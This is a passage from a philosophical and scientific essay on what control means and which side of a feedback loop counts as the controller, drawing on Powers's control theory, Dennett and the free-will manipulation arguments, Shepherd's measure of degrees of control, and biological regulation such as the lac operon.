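Only the product KE stays the same in all these cases. Powers pointed out in 1978 that this product, which he calls the loop gain, has no units, although K and E do. The product is a property of the whole loop and measures how good the control is, but since KE equals EK, it cannot show which side is the controller.

### Following the goal and following the weather

In the solutions, the heating follows the weather as closely as the room temperature follows the dial. Turning the dial up one degree in steady weather warms the room by KE/(1 + KE), or 0.99 degrees, and the heating rises by the same amount when the weather turns one degree colder and the dial stays fixed.

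If we measure temperature from the dial setting of 20 °C, the heating offsets the outdoor temperature to within 1%. The goal is then 0, the two outdoor temperatures are −25 and −35, and the heating is 24.75 and 34.65. On the Celsius scale, the room's match to the dial may seem closer, because the room is at almost exactly 20 °C while the heating differs from the outdoor temperature by a large constant. That constant depends on where the scale begins.

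Another objection is that the weather hardly affects the room, whereas the dial does affect the heating, but this difference also depends on the units. When everything is measured in degrees, turning the dial by one degree changes the heating by 0.99, and a change of one degree in the weather changes the room by only 0.0099. If we again measure heating and weather in units of ten degrees, both figures are 0.099.

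The heating even passes the first part of Powers's test. Suppose the gas pressure drops, so the burner gives 5 degrees less heat than the thermostat calls for. The room cools slightly, the thermostat calls for more, and the heating ends up only 0.05 degrees below its earlier level. It has stayed stable, at a level the weather sets, despite a factor that should have changed it. If control were only steadiness, we could say the weather controls the heater through the room. The influence also runs only one way, since forcing the heater to run harder would not change the weather.

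Powers knew that disturbances and actions are closely related, but he called the usual interpretation of this relation a behavioural illusion. Consider a bird that turns its head to follow a bug because its eyes do not move in its head. The turn matches the bug's movement because, geometrically, only a turn of that size keeps the bug's image still on the retina. The bug's movement seems to cause the turn through some precise calculation in the bird, but if the bird tracks well, the image hardly moves, so there is little image movement to cause the turn.

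In another version of the tracking task, Powers programmed the computer so that the cursor moved up to three times as far per degree of tilt for large tilts of the stick as for small ones. Most subjects didn't notice and kept the cursor as steady as before. But the graph of stick position against disturbance was now a curve, the inverse of the function in the program. An experimenter could have mistaken this curve for a law of human response, when its shape was determined by the program.

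Powers applied the same reasoning to a rat that presses a lever for food. He held that the rat controls the food, whereas B. F. Skinner had concluded that behaviour is controlled by its consequences, so that the food controls the rat. A rat that keeps its supply at three pellets a minute will press 30 times a minute if each pellet takes 10 presses, and 60 times if each takes 20. If each pellet takes 10 presses and the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat will press only 20 times a minute, and with three free pellets it will stop. According to Powers, experiments agree with this pattern, though he expected it to fail when the effort becomes extreme.

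This is a good argument against reading the relation between disturbance and action as a fact about the organism. But it does not show that the disturbance leaves the action free, because with a fixed goal and a high loop gain, the disturbance determines the action almost completely. The argument also applies in the other direction, to the room. The room's temperature closely matches the dial whether the room is large or small, well insulated or draughty, so we can learn as little about the room from this match as we can about the thermostat from the match between weather and heating.

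### A weak signal and a power supply

Powers gave a second account of the asymmetry in *An Outline of Control Theory*, also from 1988. He wrote that the amplification in a control system is more than a change of units, because a weak error signal governs a large flow of energy from an outside supply. The path back through the environment adds no energy, and some of the effect is usually lost along the way.

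This makes the asymmetry a matter of power, and the ratio of power out to power in does not depend on the units. The coil in a thermostat needs far less than a watt to move, while the heater it switches on delivers kilowatts. Only a tiny part of that heat reaches the coil in return. The units argument therefore does not apply to this physical difference between the two halves of the loop.

Requiring a power supply also excludes the boiling pan, because its steam carries off only heat that the flame has put in. In *Defining control*, posted to a mailing list devoted to this theory, Powers and Leach (1995) compared textbook definitions of control. Leach remarked that feedback is a poor way to describe systems without a continuous supply of energy. Like Kennaway's test, the power supply requirement separates active loops from passive ones. Whether it also gives an active loop a direction depends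 on which side the power supply is on.

In a steam engine, the amplifier seems to be on the wrong side. The Watt governor draws a little power from the engine's shaft to move a valve, which releases the steam that drives the engine at full power. If we draw the boundary around the governor, the engine is the amplifier, and the governor passes on less power than it receives. The engine would then control the governor by the power criterion. We can avoid this by counting the valve and the boiler as parts of the governor, but we would do so because we already regard the governor as the controller. The same choice arises in the heated room, where Horsman and colleagues count the heater as part of the plant.

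Powers's examples also make it hard to use power to decide which side is the controller. The operator of his gun turns a knob with two fingers, and the barrel swings round with such force that the lights may dim. The machine supplies all the power, but the operator controls where the barrel points. In his model of the nervous system, control systems are arranged in levels, and each level acts by setting the goals of the level below. Only the lowest level, which controls the strain in the tendons, produces physical force, while the levels above it send nerve signals. If power decided the direction of control, the higher levels would not count as controlling the muscles.

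He could answer that the gun's motor is part of the operator's action. The operator compares the direction of the barrel with the direction he wants, and the motor amplifies the result. It would then matter that the amplifier lies between the comparison and the controlled variable, but not which side of a boundary it is on. This answer covers all three cases. In the steam engine, the governor compares the actual speed with the speed it is set for, and the steam amplifies the effect of the difference.

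But applying this answer requires knowing where the comparison takes place, which the equations do not show. The air in a room combines heat from the heater with cold from outside, much as the thermostat combines the dial setting with the temperature of its coil. Calling the thermostat's combination a comparison and the air's a mere mixture means treating 20 °C as a goal and the outdoor temperature as a disturbance. In the discussion with Leach, Powers objected to a textbook that defined control as manipulating an object so that it serves a certain purpose, because its author had not said whose purpose, but he needs to answer the same question for his own account of amplification.

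## Control as bringing a system into the state one wants

Powers's account of control left open whose purpose makes one input to a loop a goal and the other a disturbance. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the controller's wants part of the definition. In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, he proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. This definition requires a controller that wants something, but not a sensor or a steady result.

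### The range, the ability and the want

The words "normal states" limit what A must be able to do. Being unable to make a car fly does not reduce a driver's control, because cars do not fly. But if the steering jams, the driver can no longer bring about some states that the car is capable of, and Dennett says that the driver lacks control to that extent. In a later lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) adds that each independent way a thing can move needs its own control. A pilot whose rudder has jammed may still control an aircraft's speed but not its heading.

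The definition does not specify who decides what is normal. Suppose a heater can hold a room at any temperature from 5 to 25 °C in January but cannot cool it in July. It has nearly full control over the winter range of temperatures, but much less over the range for the whole year.

"Can" makes control an ability, which A may have without using. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal can stop the car, even if they never press it. On Powers's account, the instructor controls the speed only while acting to keep it near some value.

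Dennett (2017) argues in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* that people can have such abilities even in a deterministic world, including abilities to do things they don't actually do. He uses an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. If Austin tried ten more putts like it and sank nine, that would be evidence that he had the ability. The grass would be a little drier each time and Austin a little more tired, but Dennett argues that the experiment needs this variation, because an ability has to hold up under slightly different conditions. Replaying the same putt with every atom in the same place would show nothing about Austin as a golfer. Likewise, a car going at 60 miles an hour can go at 80, though only if the driver presses harder on the pedal.

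The word "whichever" in Dennett's definition means that an agent cannot gain control by wanting only what will happen anyway. In *The Little Prince*, a king who claims to rule the sun orders it to set, but only at sunset. He gets what he wants every evening but does not control the sun, because it would not set at noon if he wanted it to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases explicitly by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. The paper addresses the debate about losing control of AI, but its definition applies to any actor that can set goals. It also requires the actor to be able to choose and revise its goals, whereas Dennett takes the wants as given.

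### Why the past does not control us

Dennett needed the definition for an argument about free will. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together fix everything a person does. Many people conclude that the past controls us and that we therefore do not control ourselves. Dennett accepts the premise but not the conclusion, because he thinks causing something is not the same as controlling it.

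The first of his two reasons is that the past has no desires. Nothing in the state of the world a million years ago foresaw what a particular person would choose for breakfast or preferred one breakfast to another. The present environment has no desires either. A gust of wind can push a car towards the ditch, but it does not change direction to defeat the driver's correction, whereas a passenger who grabs the wheel because they want the car in the ditch will pull harder when the driver resists.

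The second reason is that the past gets no feedback about what we do now, so it cannot correct us. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett compares the past to NASA engineers whose spacecraft has gone out of range. Sunlight reflected from the Earth still reaches the craft, so the Earth still affects it, but the engineers no longer control it. In the 2019 lecture, Dennett makes the same point with drones and ballistic trajectories, noting that everything a drone pilot does depends on current information about the effects of each push on the joystick.

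Only the first reason follows from the definition. A gunner who has worked out the range can drop a shell on whichever house they want without seeing where it lands, provided the wind does not change. By the definition, the gunner controls where the shell goes until it is fired. A controller needs feedback when disturbances are unpredictable, as they nearly always are, so feedback is better understood as a practical requirement for control than as a separate part of what control is.

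The past also includes people who wanted particular results. A grandfather may leave his granddaughter money in his will only if she trains as a doctor. He can no longer find out what she does, but he wanted a result and arranged for it, so it would be natural to say he still has some control over her. Dennett's argument holds for the past as a whole and for the parts of it in which nobody had plans for us.

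The phrase "beyond our control" raises a more serious difficulty. The philosopher Gregg Caruso holds that the way we are is ultimately due to factors beyond our control. In an exchange quoted in Philosophics' *Moral Responsibility* (2022), Dennett replies that this is true only of unfortunate people who could not become autonomous during their upbringing, and that the point is obvious once one separates control from causation. But by Dennett's own definition, nobody controls their genes or their infancy, because nobody can bring either into whichever state they want. This is true even if genes and infancy do not control anyone.

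Dennett answers this without relying on the definition. He argues that a person's choices can influence their later choices, for example by forming a habit, so adults are partly responsible for their characters. He concedes in the 2017 essay that tracing this process back far enough leads to luck, but he thinks the luck rules out only an ultimate kind of responsibility, which would require people to have created themselves.

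### Measuring an agent's control

Dennett's definition allows for degrees of control but gives no way to measure them. Shepherd (2013) makes the most detailed attempt to do so in *The contours of control*, a paper on intentional action. He starts from an agent whose intention has a plan as its content, and asks how well the agent's behaviour matches that plan.

A match between the intended state and the outcome is not enough for control. In Shepherd's example, Frankie, a hopeless baseball player, shuts his eyes, swings wildly with the intention of hitting a home run, and hits one. His intention caused the home run, but he did not control where the ball went. If the pitch had been an inch higher or a mile an hour faster, he would have missed. He lacked the ability to repeat the hit under slightly different conditions, which is the ability Austin's ten putts were also meant to reveal.

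Shepherd therefore measures an agent's control as the fraction of attempts that would succeed if the agent tried to carry out a given intention in a large set of circumstances. The fraction depends on how close a result must come to count as a success. Suppose Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and lands within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11 if success requires a hit, 0.46 if it requires landing within an inch and 0.82 if it requires landing within five inches.

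The number also depends on which circumstances the set includes. Shepherd calls control "hot" when the agent has motives that interfere with the intention, such as fear, and "cold" when there are none. Nic makes 91% of his free throws but misses when a close game depends on him, as he has in other close games, so he has high cold control and low hot control. Shepherd also separates "narrow" control, for which only the agent's condition varies, from "wide" control, for which the surroundings vary too. An amateur darts player who throws well in his own pub with his own darts may have nearly as much narrow control as a professional but much less wide control.

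Shepherd concludes that an agent's total control over something is not a precise quantity. He requires the set of circumstances to be large and "well-selected", meaning roughly that it gives an interesting measure, and what is interesting depends on the question. The account is therefore less objective than its numerical values make it seem. But it is more explicit than Dennett's "normal states", since anyone who reports a degree of control has to specify the goal, how exactly it must be met and under what conditions.

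The philosopher Stephen Kearns distinguishes three kinds of degree: how reliably an agent produces a result, how fine-grained the result is, and how many states of affairs the agent controls. A tightrope walker controls their body to a high degree in all three ways. Shepherd's success rate covers the first, and his levels of closeness cover much of the second. Dennett's range of states is nearer to the third. A thermostat ranks high on the first because it keeps a room within a degree of its setting all winter, but it ranks low on the third because it controls only temperature.

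The success rate also helps rule out accidental successes, which a simple definition in terms of wanting and getting would count as control. A philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over by accident. His intention caused the result he wanted, yet he did not knock the glass over intentionally. According to Shepherd, this is because intentions do not usually succeed in this way. An action is an exercise of control only if its result is within the agent's normal range and comes about through the causes normally responsible for the agent's successes.

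One could object that a nervous enough philosopher might shake every time, so that shaking would be his normal way of succeeding. The best answer is to consider different circumstances. If someone moved the glass to the other side of the table, he could still reach it by moving his hand deliberately, but shaking would not take his hand there. Shepherd later developed the account in *The Shape of Agency* (2021), which extends it to skill and knowledge.

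Shepherd's account relates an agent to a plan, so it does not determine which of two systems controls the other. It is asymmetric in a different way, because the agent has to bring the behaviour into line with the plan. Frankie could have made the two match perfectly after every strike-out by deciding that he had intended it, but he would then have been fitting the plan to the behaviour.

### What a thermostat wants

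If control required wants in the everyday sense, the thermostat, the standard example of a controller, would not control the room, because people do not ordinarily think that a coil of metal wants anything. *Elbow Room* allows for something "like" a desire, and Dennett had already worked out how a machine might have one. In an autobiographical essay in Philosophy Now, he describes the intentional stance, the strategy of interpreting an object as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One can adopt it towards a person, an animal or a thermostat, which can be said to "want" to keep a certain temperature.

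*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* considers what could justify ascribing wants to things like thermostats. On the most permissive answer, no justification is necessary, because people may look at a thing however they like. Thermostats can then be said to have wants, but so can the weather. When a night turns colder, the heating rises to match, so one could say that the cold air wants a certain amount of heating and gets it. If anyone may ascribe wants to anything, we cannot use wants to determine which system controls the other.

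The *Comments* prefer a stricter answer, on which an explanation in terms of wants has to reveal a pattern that a physical explanation would miss. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour, but "it wants food" does. By this standard, neither the weather nor a mechanical thermostat wants anything. The bending of one metal coil explains everything the thermostat does.

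On the stricter answer, only the householder controls the room. Chin and colleagues reach a similar result by separating the *entity*, which sets goals, from the *system*, which the entity uses to achieve them. The thermostat would be part of the system. This works well while somebody is at home to change the setting. But if the householder dies, the thermostat will keep the empty house at 20 °C for as long as the gas stays on, and most people would say that it is still controlling the temperature. The body temperature of a sleeping mammal is a harder case, because nobody ever set it.

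Keeping these cases requires counting goals built into a mechanism as wants. This is reasonable, and it is probably what Dennett's word "like" was for, but it loses part of what the definition was supposed to provide. The position of the thermostat's contact then counts as a goal because of how the device works or what it is for, not because anyone wants 20 °C now. Wants can determine the direction of control for people and most animals, but calling a simple machine's setting a want leaves Powers's problem unsolved.

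### Hidden manipulators

If control depends on wants, it should matter whether a person's choices come from somebody's plan or from past events that nobody planned. Manipulation arguments against compatibilism, the view that free will and moral responsibility can exist in a deterministic world, challenge this.

Pereboom (2017), in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, describes a man, Plum, who kills another man, White, for selfish reasons. A team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states at any time by a kind of radio. Just before Plum starts to think about killing White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that this will lead him to decide on murder. If they had not pressed it, he would have decided otherwise. Yet Plum is often selfish anyway, he approves of his desire to kill, the desire is not irresistible, and he would have refrained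 if he had been presented with different reasons. He therefore meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility, but Pereboom thinks he does not deserve blame.

He then changes the story step by step. In the second case the neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life, in the third his family and community train him to be egoistic, and in the last Plum grows up normally in a deterministic world. Pereboom challenges compatibilists to find a difference between two neighbouring cases that makes Plum responsible in one but not the other. If there is none, Plum is not responsible in the last case either.

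Dennett's definition clearly distinguishes the cases. The neuroscientists want White dead and can steer Plum to kill him, while in the last case nobody steers Plum. In the 2019 lecture, Dennett develops this idea from Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agrees, but adds that loving one's strings includes protecting them from people who would take hold of them. A free agent therefore needs to keep some thoughts private from other people, but not from the Big Bang, which cannot try to control anyone.

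Pereboom had already answered this kind of reply in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance. The machine has no wants, but it affects Plum's brain in the same way. If Plum was not to blame when the neuroscientists manipulated him, he hardly seems to be to blame when the machine does.

In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the manipulation happens much earlier. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Knowing the laws and complete state of a deterministic universe, she assembles a fertilised egg that will grow into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man who will decide after careful thought to bring the event about. According to the argument, Ernie is not responsible for what he does, and his origin does not differ in any relevant way from anyone else's. It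 would follow that nobody in such a universe is responsible for what they do.

Some compatibilists reply that manipulated agents can be responsible. Michael McKenna accepts that Plum may be to blame in every case and suggests going through the cases in reverse. Someone who starts with the ordinary Plum, and is not already convinced that determinism excuses him, can carry that doubt back to the case with the neuroscientists. Pereboom acknowledges that some philosophers blame Plum, but says that many of the people surveyed do not. Dennett cites a 2005 study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which majorities of 60 to 80% agreed with compatibilist statements. The two results are compatible if people think that a manipulator matters and determinism does not, though the people in the two surveys answered different questions. Neither result shows that the people surveyed are right.

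Pereboom's chance machine is a strong reply on whether Plum deserves blame, but a much weaker objection to Dennett's definition of control. The machine determines what Plum does, but it would be odd to say that it controls him, and Pereboom's argument does not depend on that claim. Pereboom agrees that people in a deterministic world shape and control their actions in robust ways. He denies only that they have the control required to deserve blame, which is a further condition on the agent, not a relation to a second controller. Dennett can therefore be right that the past does not control us, even if this does less to support moral responsibility than he hoped.

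Shepherd's measure gives the same result when applied to Plum. Shepherd measures control by how often an agent carries out a given intention, and he says that his account doesn't cover how the agent came to have it. Plum therefore has as much control over the killing as any other murderer with the same aim and skill. The neuroscientists also control Plum, so a person can have a great deal of control while someone else controls them.

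Diana is harder to classify. She meets Dennett's definition for the one event she wants, because she could have made a different egg if she had wanted a different event. But like the gunner, she does all her controlling in advance, and she never has to look at Ernie again. If lightning had put the same atoms together, Ernie would have lived the same life without anyone controlling him in this way, so examining Ernie alone would not reveal whether anyone did.

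### Where the direction comes from

Under Dennett's definition, control is not asymmetric in the logician's sense. If A can drive B into whichever state A wants, B may still be able to do the same to A, perhaps with respect to different states, as can happen between two people. A and B can also be the same, since the 2019 lecture describes free will as an ability to control oneself. When only one party controls the other, this is because of what the two want and can do.

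These facts are often enough to decide a case. The missile's operator and the person with the ice pack count as controllers, since the missile and the heater don't want them to be in any particular state. We can also exclude the exploding reactor without appealing to modes of operation, because nobody could say which state it wanted its operators in, and it could not have put them into any state other than the one they ended up in.

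If both sides want something, we have to compare their abilities to decide which one is the controller. A guard wants a prisoner to stay in the cell, and the prisoner wants the guard to bring water. On Shepherd's measure, the guard might have a success rate of 0.99 and the prisoner 0.6. But these rates are for different goals, so comparing them doesn't settle who controls whom. The guard's rate would be much lower if the goal were to make the prisoner confess.

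The direction of control can also change while the physical connection stays the same. A dog's lead pulls about equally hard at both ends. The owner controls where they go if the owner wants to go home and can make the dog come along, but the dog is in control if it wants to chase a squirrel and is strong enough to drag the owner with it.

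## Control as constraint in living systems

Biologists say that one part of a cell controls another, although a bacterium that changes from one food to another wants nothing in the everyday sense, and nobody set a mammal's body temperature. Several theorists have tried to explain this kind of control without referring to anyone's wishes. They define a controller as a structure that channels a process and is not changed by it, and they consider the controllers that a signal can switch the most important.

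### Laws and constraints

The physicist Howard Pattee worked on this problem in a series of papers, including the 1973 essay "The Physical Basis and Origin of Hierarchical Control", which Pattee and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2012) reprint in *Laws, Language and Life*. His earlier paper *Physical Conditions for Primitive Functional Hierarchies* starts from the origin of life. The processes that came before life were ordinary physics and presumably followed exact laws with no extra rules. Pattee counts a collection of matter as alive only if it also collectively controls its individual molecules. But the molecules still obey the laws of physics, so it is hard to see what is left for the collection to control. In *Physical Problems of Decision-Making Constraints*, Pattee (1973) asks whether living matter is a reason to reconsider the principles of physics.

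The theorists who followed him found an answer in the concept of a *constraint*, which Winning and Bechtel (2018), in *Rethinking Causality in Biological and Neural Mechanisms*, trace to classical mechanics. A particle can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so describing its position and orientation takes six numbers. Two free particles need twelve, but if a rigid bond joins them, six are enough, because they move as one object. A slope similarly limits where a marble can roll. Physicists can't derive the bond or the slope from the laws of force alone, so they have to find out which constraints are present and add them to the equations.

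A constraint rules out possibilities, which is also how Joslyn used the word. Winning and Bechtel add that a constraint makes likely some outcomes that would otherwise almost never occur. For example, a cylinder keeps steam from spreading in all directions, as it would in the open air, so the steam pushes a piston.

Winning and Bechtel use constraints to separate control from production. Philosophers usually explain a biological mechanism by listing its parts and showing how each operation brings about the next. Winning and Bechtel object that this leaves out control, which is causal but involves more than production. In a heated room, burning gas produces the heat, and a valve controls how much gas burns.

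*Control Hierarchies* (2021), a chapter on Pattee's work, describes Pattee as treating control as a *time-dependent* constraint, and Winning and Bechtel also rely on constraints that vary. A valve is a constraint of this kind because it opens and closes, while a slope does not change as a marble rolls down it.

### A difference in time scale

The most exact definition comes from Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*. A material structure C is a constraint on a process P if two things are true on the time scale characteristic of P:

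1. P does not locally affect C.
2. C makes an observable difference to P.

An enzyme splits lactose, the sugar in milk, into two smaller sugars. The reaction hardly ever happens without the enzyme, so the enzyme makes a difference to it. The enzyme also comes out of each reaction unchanged, while the lactose is gone. For Bich and colleagues, control in living things is an asymmetric interaction of this kind. They contrast it with the biologist Robert Rosen's definition, in which control brings a system to "the state we desire it to be". An enzyme can control a reaction without an observer who desires a particular state.

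The asymmetry between an enzyme and the cell's reactions depends on the time scale. The reactions do not affect the enzyme over the fraction of a second that one reaction takes. Over days they do, because enzymes eventually fall apart and the cell has to build new ones with energy and materials that its reactions supply. Similarly, a river's banks direct today's water, although the water moves the banks over centuries.

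Bich and colleagues describe the whole cell as a circle of such constraints. The enzymes and the outer membrane each channel processes that help rebuild the other constraints. Each dependence runs in one direction over a short time scale, but over a longer one the constraints depend on each other.

This definition is broad. The membrane counts as a controller because it keeps molecules from drifting away, so the walls of a heated room should count too, though they only buffer its temperature. A thermostat differs from a wall because it responds to the air temperature. That seems to violate the first condition, since the heating then affects its own constraint. The word "locally" avoids the problem because the gas doesn't move the valve by flowing through it. The valve closes only after heat has traveled through the air to the coil.

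The two conditions still do not settle the direction of control. Suppose the process is the bending of the thermostat's coil. The air in the room clearly affects the coil as it bends, while the coil has no noticeable effect on the air. By the definition, the air would be a constraint on the thermostat. One can reply that the air supplies the heat that bends the coil rather than channeling it, and Bich and colleagues do describe constraints as structures that harness a flow. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on a distinction between harnessing a flow and supplying it, which the two conditions do not include.

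### How a bacterium changes its food

Bich and colleagues reserve the word *regulation* for control over other constraints. One of their main examples is the *lac* operon, a set of genes that bacteria use to make three enzymes for lactose, which Jacob and Monod made famous in 1961. The cell gets energy more efficiently from glucose, so it uses glucose first. It also doesn't have the space or energy to make every enzyme all the time.

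To make the enzymes, the cell first has to copy the genes into RNA. A molecule called RNA polymerase does the copying, starting from a stretch of DNA called the promoter. Two proteins determine whether it can:

1. When there is no lactose, a protein called the *lac repressor* sits on a nearby stretch of DNA, the operator, and blocks the copying.
2. When lactose enters the cell, a molecule that the cell makes from it attaches to the repressor. The repressor changes shape and lets go of the DNA.
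3. The polymerase still works poorly without a second protein, CAP, which attaches to the promoter only when it carries a small molecule called cyclic AMP. The cell has plenty of cyclic AMP when glucose is absent and little when glucose is present.
4. With the repressor gone and CAP in place, the polymerase copies the genes, and the cell makes the enzymes and digests the lactose.

The four combinations of sugars give these results:

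| Glucose | Lactose | Repressor | CAP | Copying of the genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | absent | on the DNA | inactive | low |
| present | present | off the DNA | inactive | low |
| absent | absent | on the DNA | active | low |
| absent | present | off the DNA | active | high |

The process here is the copying of the genes, and the constraints on it are the repressor and CAP. The signals are the molecules whose levels depend on the two sugars. These signals set the constraints from minute to minute, but the shapes of the two proteins determine which signals affect them and how, and the cell inherits those shapes through its DNA. The link between lactose and the genes for its digestion is a rule in Joslyn's terms, and not a law of nature, because nothing in the chemistry of lactose requires it to switch those genes on.

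Biologists often switch the genes on with IPTG, a synthetic molecule that binds to the repressor but that the enzymes cannot break down. The cell then makes the enzymes even when there is no lactose to digest.

The loop is also closed, because the enzymes use up the lactose and the repressor then returns to the DNA. Turchin's distinction between action and perception fits this loop well. The repressor blocks production of the enzymes that would break down the lactose, while the lactose affects the genes by changing the repressor's shape. The repressor has two main states, on the DNA or off it, like a thermostat's contact.

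### Regulation and shared stability

Cells also keep quantities steady without a separate regulator. Bich and colleagues describe a chain of reactions in which the final product attaches to an enzyme near the start and slows it down, so the cell makes less of the product when it builds up. They find only one constraint in this loop, the enzyme. The product's attachment to the enzyme is a chemical interaction that changes the constraint, not a second act of control.

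Other systems, like the meadow of rabbits and grass, have feedback and stay stable without a controller. The biologist Tibor Gánti proposed a model cell, the *chemoton*, in which three cycles drive each other. One digests nutrients, one copies a template molecule and one builds the membrane. In simulations, a change in the food supply spreads through all three cycles, and they adjust together.

Bich and colleagues set five conditions for regulation. The cell must make the regulator. The regulator must work independently of the reactions that produce it, which they call *dynamical decoupling*. A specific change inside or outside the cell must trigger the regulator. The regulator must then shift the cell from one way of working to another, and the new way must cope with the change. A thermostat fails the first condition because the room it controls does not make it. On this account, it can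 control the room but not regulate it in the biological sense.

Decoupling is the most important of the five. In ordinary metabolism, a reaction uses and produces substances in fixed proportions, so a change in one amount changes others. But some properties of a molecule do not depend on these amounts. For example, the supply of building blocks limits how many of each a chain molecule can contain, but not their order. The *lac* repressor works because of its structure. The sugar changes the repressor's shape but not its copy number, which Bich and colleagues report stays at about four per cell.

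The line between regulation and simple feedback is less sharp than this suggests. Bich and colleagues hold that a metabolite's concentration cannot directly trigger a regulator, yet the repressor and CAP respond to molecules whose concentrations depend on metabolism. The number of repressors also matters, since a cell with none could not shut the genes off and a cell with far more than usual would shut them off more firmly.

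A clearer difference is that the repressor only regulates. The enzyme at the start of the chain both receives the signal and carries out a reaction. The repressor carries out no metabolic reaction and affects metabolism only through the supply of other constraints, so it is as easy to distinguish from the rest of the cell as a thermostat is from a heater.

### Changing the terms of an interaction

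The repressor is one part of a bacterium controlling another, which leaves open whether the whole bacterium controls anything in its surroundings. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require an agent to be the active source of its interaction with the environment, not merely to exchange matter and energy with it. They call this condition *interactional asymmetry*.

They consider and reject two simpler criteria. One is that the agent supplies the energy. This works for a swimming bacterium, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings, and flying to a target is still something the bird does. Powers's gun raises a similar problem, since its motor does all the work while the operator decides where it points.

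The other criterion is that the agent's changes come first and influence what follows, which an observer might detect with statistics. Barandiaran and colleagues compare diving off a cliff into the sea with falling off it. Gravity and the air dominate both descents except for a split second at the start, so statistical measures would probably miss the difference unless an observer could record many nearly identical dives and falls.

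Their own criterion is weaker than causation. They write S for the state of the agent and E for the state of the environment:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q.

Q is the set of conditions under which the two interact, such as the solid ground under the diver's feet. The first two equations have the same form, since each side's change depends on both states. The third applies only to the agent, which changes part of Q during some interval T in a way that depends on its own state. The diver's muscles act for a moment, and the diver goes from standing on the ground to falling freely. The bird tilts its wings to change how the wind acts on it. An agent must make such changes systematically and repeatedly, but not necessarily all the time.

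This could answer Jacobs, who found no asymmetry between the Watt governor and its engine because each appears in the other's equations. The third equation belongs to only one side. But an engineer can treat the position of a steam valve either as a condition on the flow or as another variable with its own equation, and the second choice restores the symmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints cannot be rewritten in this way, and give the diver's relation to the cliff edge as an example. However, a marble that rolls off a table also crosses an edge because of its own motion, and it is not an agent. The requirement of systematic and repeated change, together with two further conditions, excludes the marble, which the equations alone do not.

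Agency requires *individuality* and *normativity*. An agent must maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, and it must regulate its interactions by a norm of its own, such as what it needs to survive. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of a tremor, but the tremor follows no norm, so it is not an action. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten's temperature stays where it needs to be, but the mother is the active party. A thermostat actively changes the flow of heat, repeatedly and systematically, but it does not maintain itself, and its norm comes from whoever sets the dial.

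### Controllers without a top level

Barandiaran and colleagues disagree with Bich and colleagues about where regulation takes place. Both discuss bacteria that swim towards useful chemicals and away from harmful ones. In the mechanism Bich and colleagues describe, a protein called CheY is attached to a receptor. When a change in the surrounding chemicals activates the receptor, CheY gains a phosphate group, detaches and binds to the motor of the flagella, the cell's rotating tails. The motor reverses, and the bacterium stops swimming straight and tumbles, which changes its direction. Metabolism supplies the mechanism's energy and parts, but the signal does not depend on metabolism. Bich and colleagues count the receptor and its messengers as a regulator because of this independence.

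Barandiaran and colleagues deny that a separate part can be in charge of an agent. They argue that a part that followed a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the other parts, would constrain the agent from outside. They accept as an agent a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism.

The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. Suppose a bacterium swam towards any chemical that fitted its receptors, including chemicals it could not use. Its signalling proteins would still control its flagella, but there would be less reason to say the bacterium as a whole was controlling its movements for its own sake.

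An organism contains a vast number of control mechanisms, which often act on each other. In *Grounding cognition*, Bechtel and Bich (2021) base decision-making on these mechanisms, because an organism has to regulate how it finds food, repairs itself and moves. In *Organization needs organization*, Bich and Bechtel (2022) argue that the mechanisms form a *heterarchy*, a network of controllers with no single top level, and that such a network can coordinate an organism without central direction.

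In mammals, for example, some cells in the pancreas release insulin, which lowers blood sugar, and others release glucagon, which raises it. Insulin inhibits the cells that release glucagon, while glucagon stimulates the cells that release insulin. Nerves from the brain affect both kinds of cell, and the brain responds to insulin and blood sugar.

This is hard to fit into the theory of metasystem transitions, in which each new level controls the one below it. The pancreas and the brain are not arranged as a higher and a lower level. If the direction of control depended on which part was higher, control would often have no direction.

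The best reply starts from Bich and colleagues' description of basic control as local, with a structure acting on a given process. The *lac* repressor blocks transcription of the *lac* genes whether or not something else controls the repressor's own production. Each control relation can therefore have a direction even if the controllers cannot be ranked overall, just as rock, paper, scissors has a winner for each pair of different choices but no best choice. Insulin and glucagon act on each other directly but affect different processes, since insulin restrains the release of glucagon and glucagon promotes the release of insulin.

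This preserves the direction of each link but does not identify a controller for the whole network. Physiologists can say what promotes or restrains insulin release, but they cannot infer from this that any one organ controls blood sugar.

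## Whether the direction of control lies in the loop or in its description

If a network of organs can keep blood sugar steady without any one of them being the controller, perhaps simpler loops have no controller either until somebody describes them as having one. Several cyberneticians held roughly this view. Others have tried to find the direction of control in the loop itself, by changing its parts one at a time or measuring the information that passes between them.

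### The case for the observer

Glanville (1982), in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, started from the usual statement that the thermostat controls the heating system. But the air temperature makes the thermostat switch, and the heating system helps to produce that temperature. Glanville concluded that the heating system "at least partially controls the thermostat". The control is partial because the weather and the oven also affect the air temperature. He held that "controller" is a role, and that which part has it depends on a point of view.

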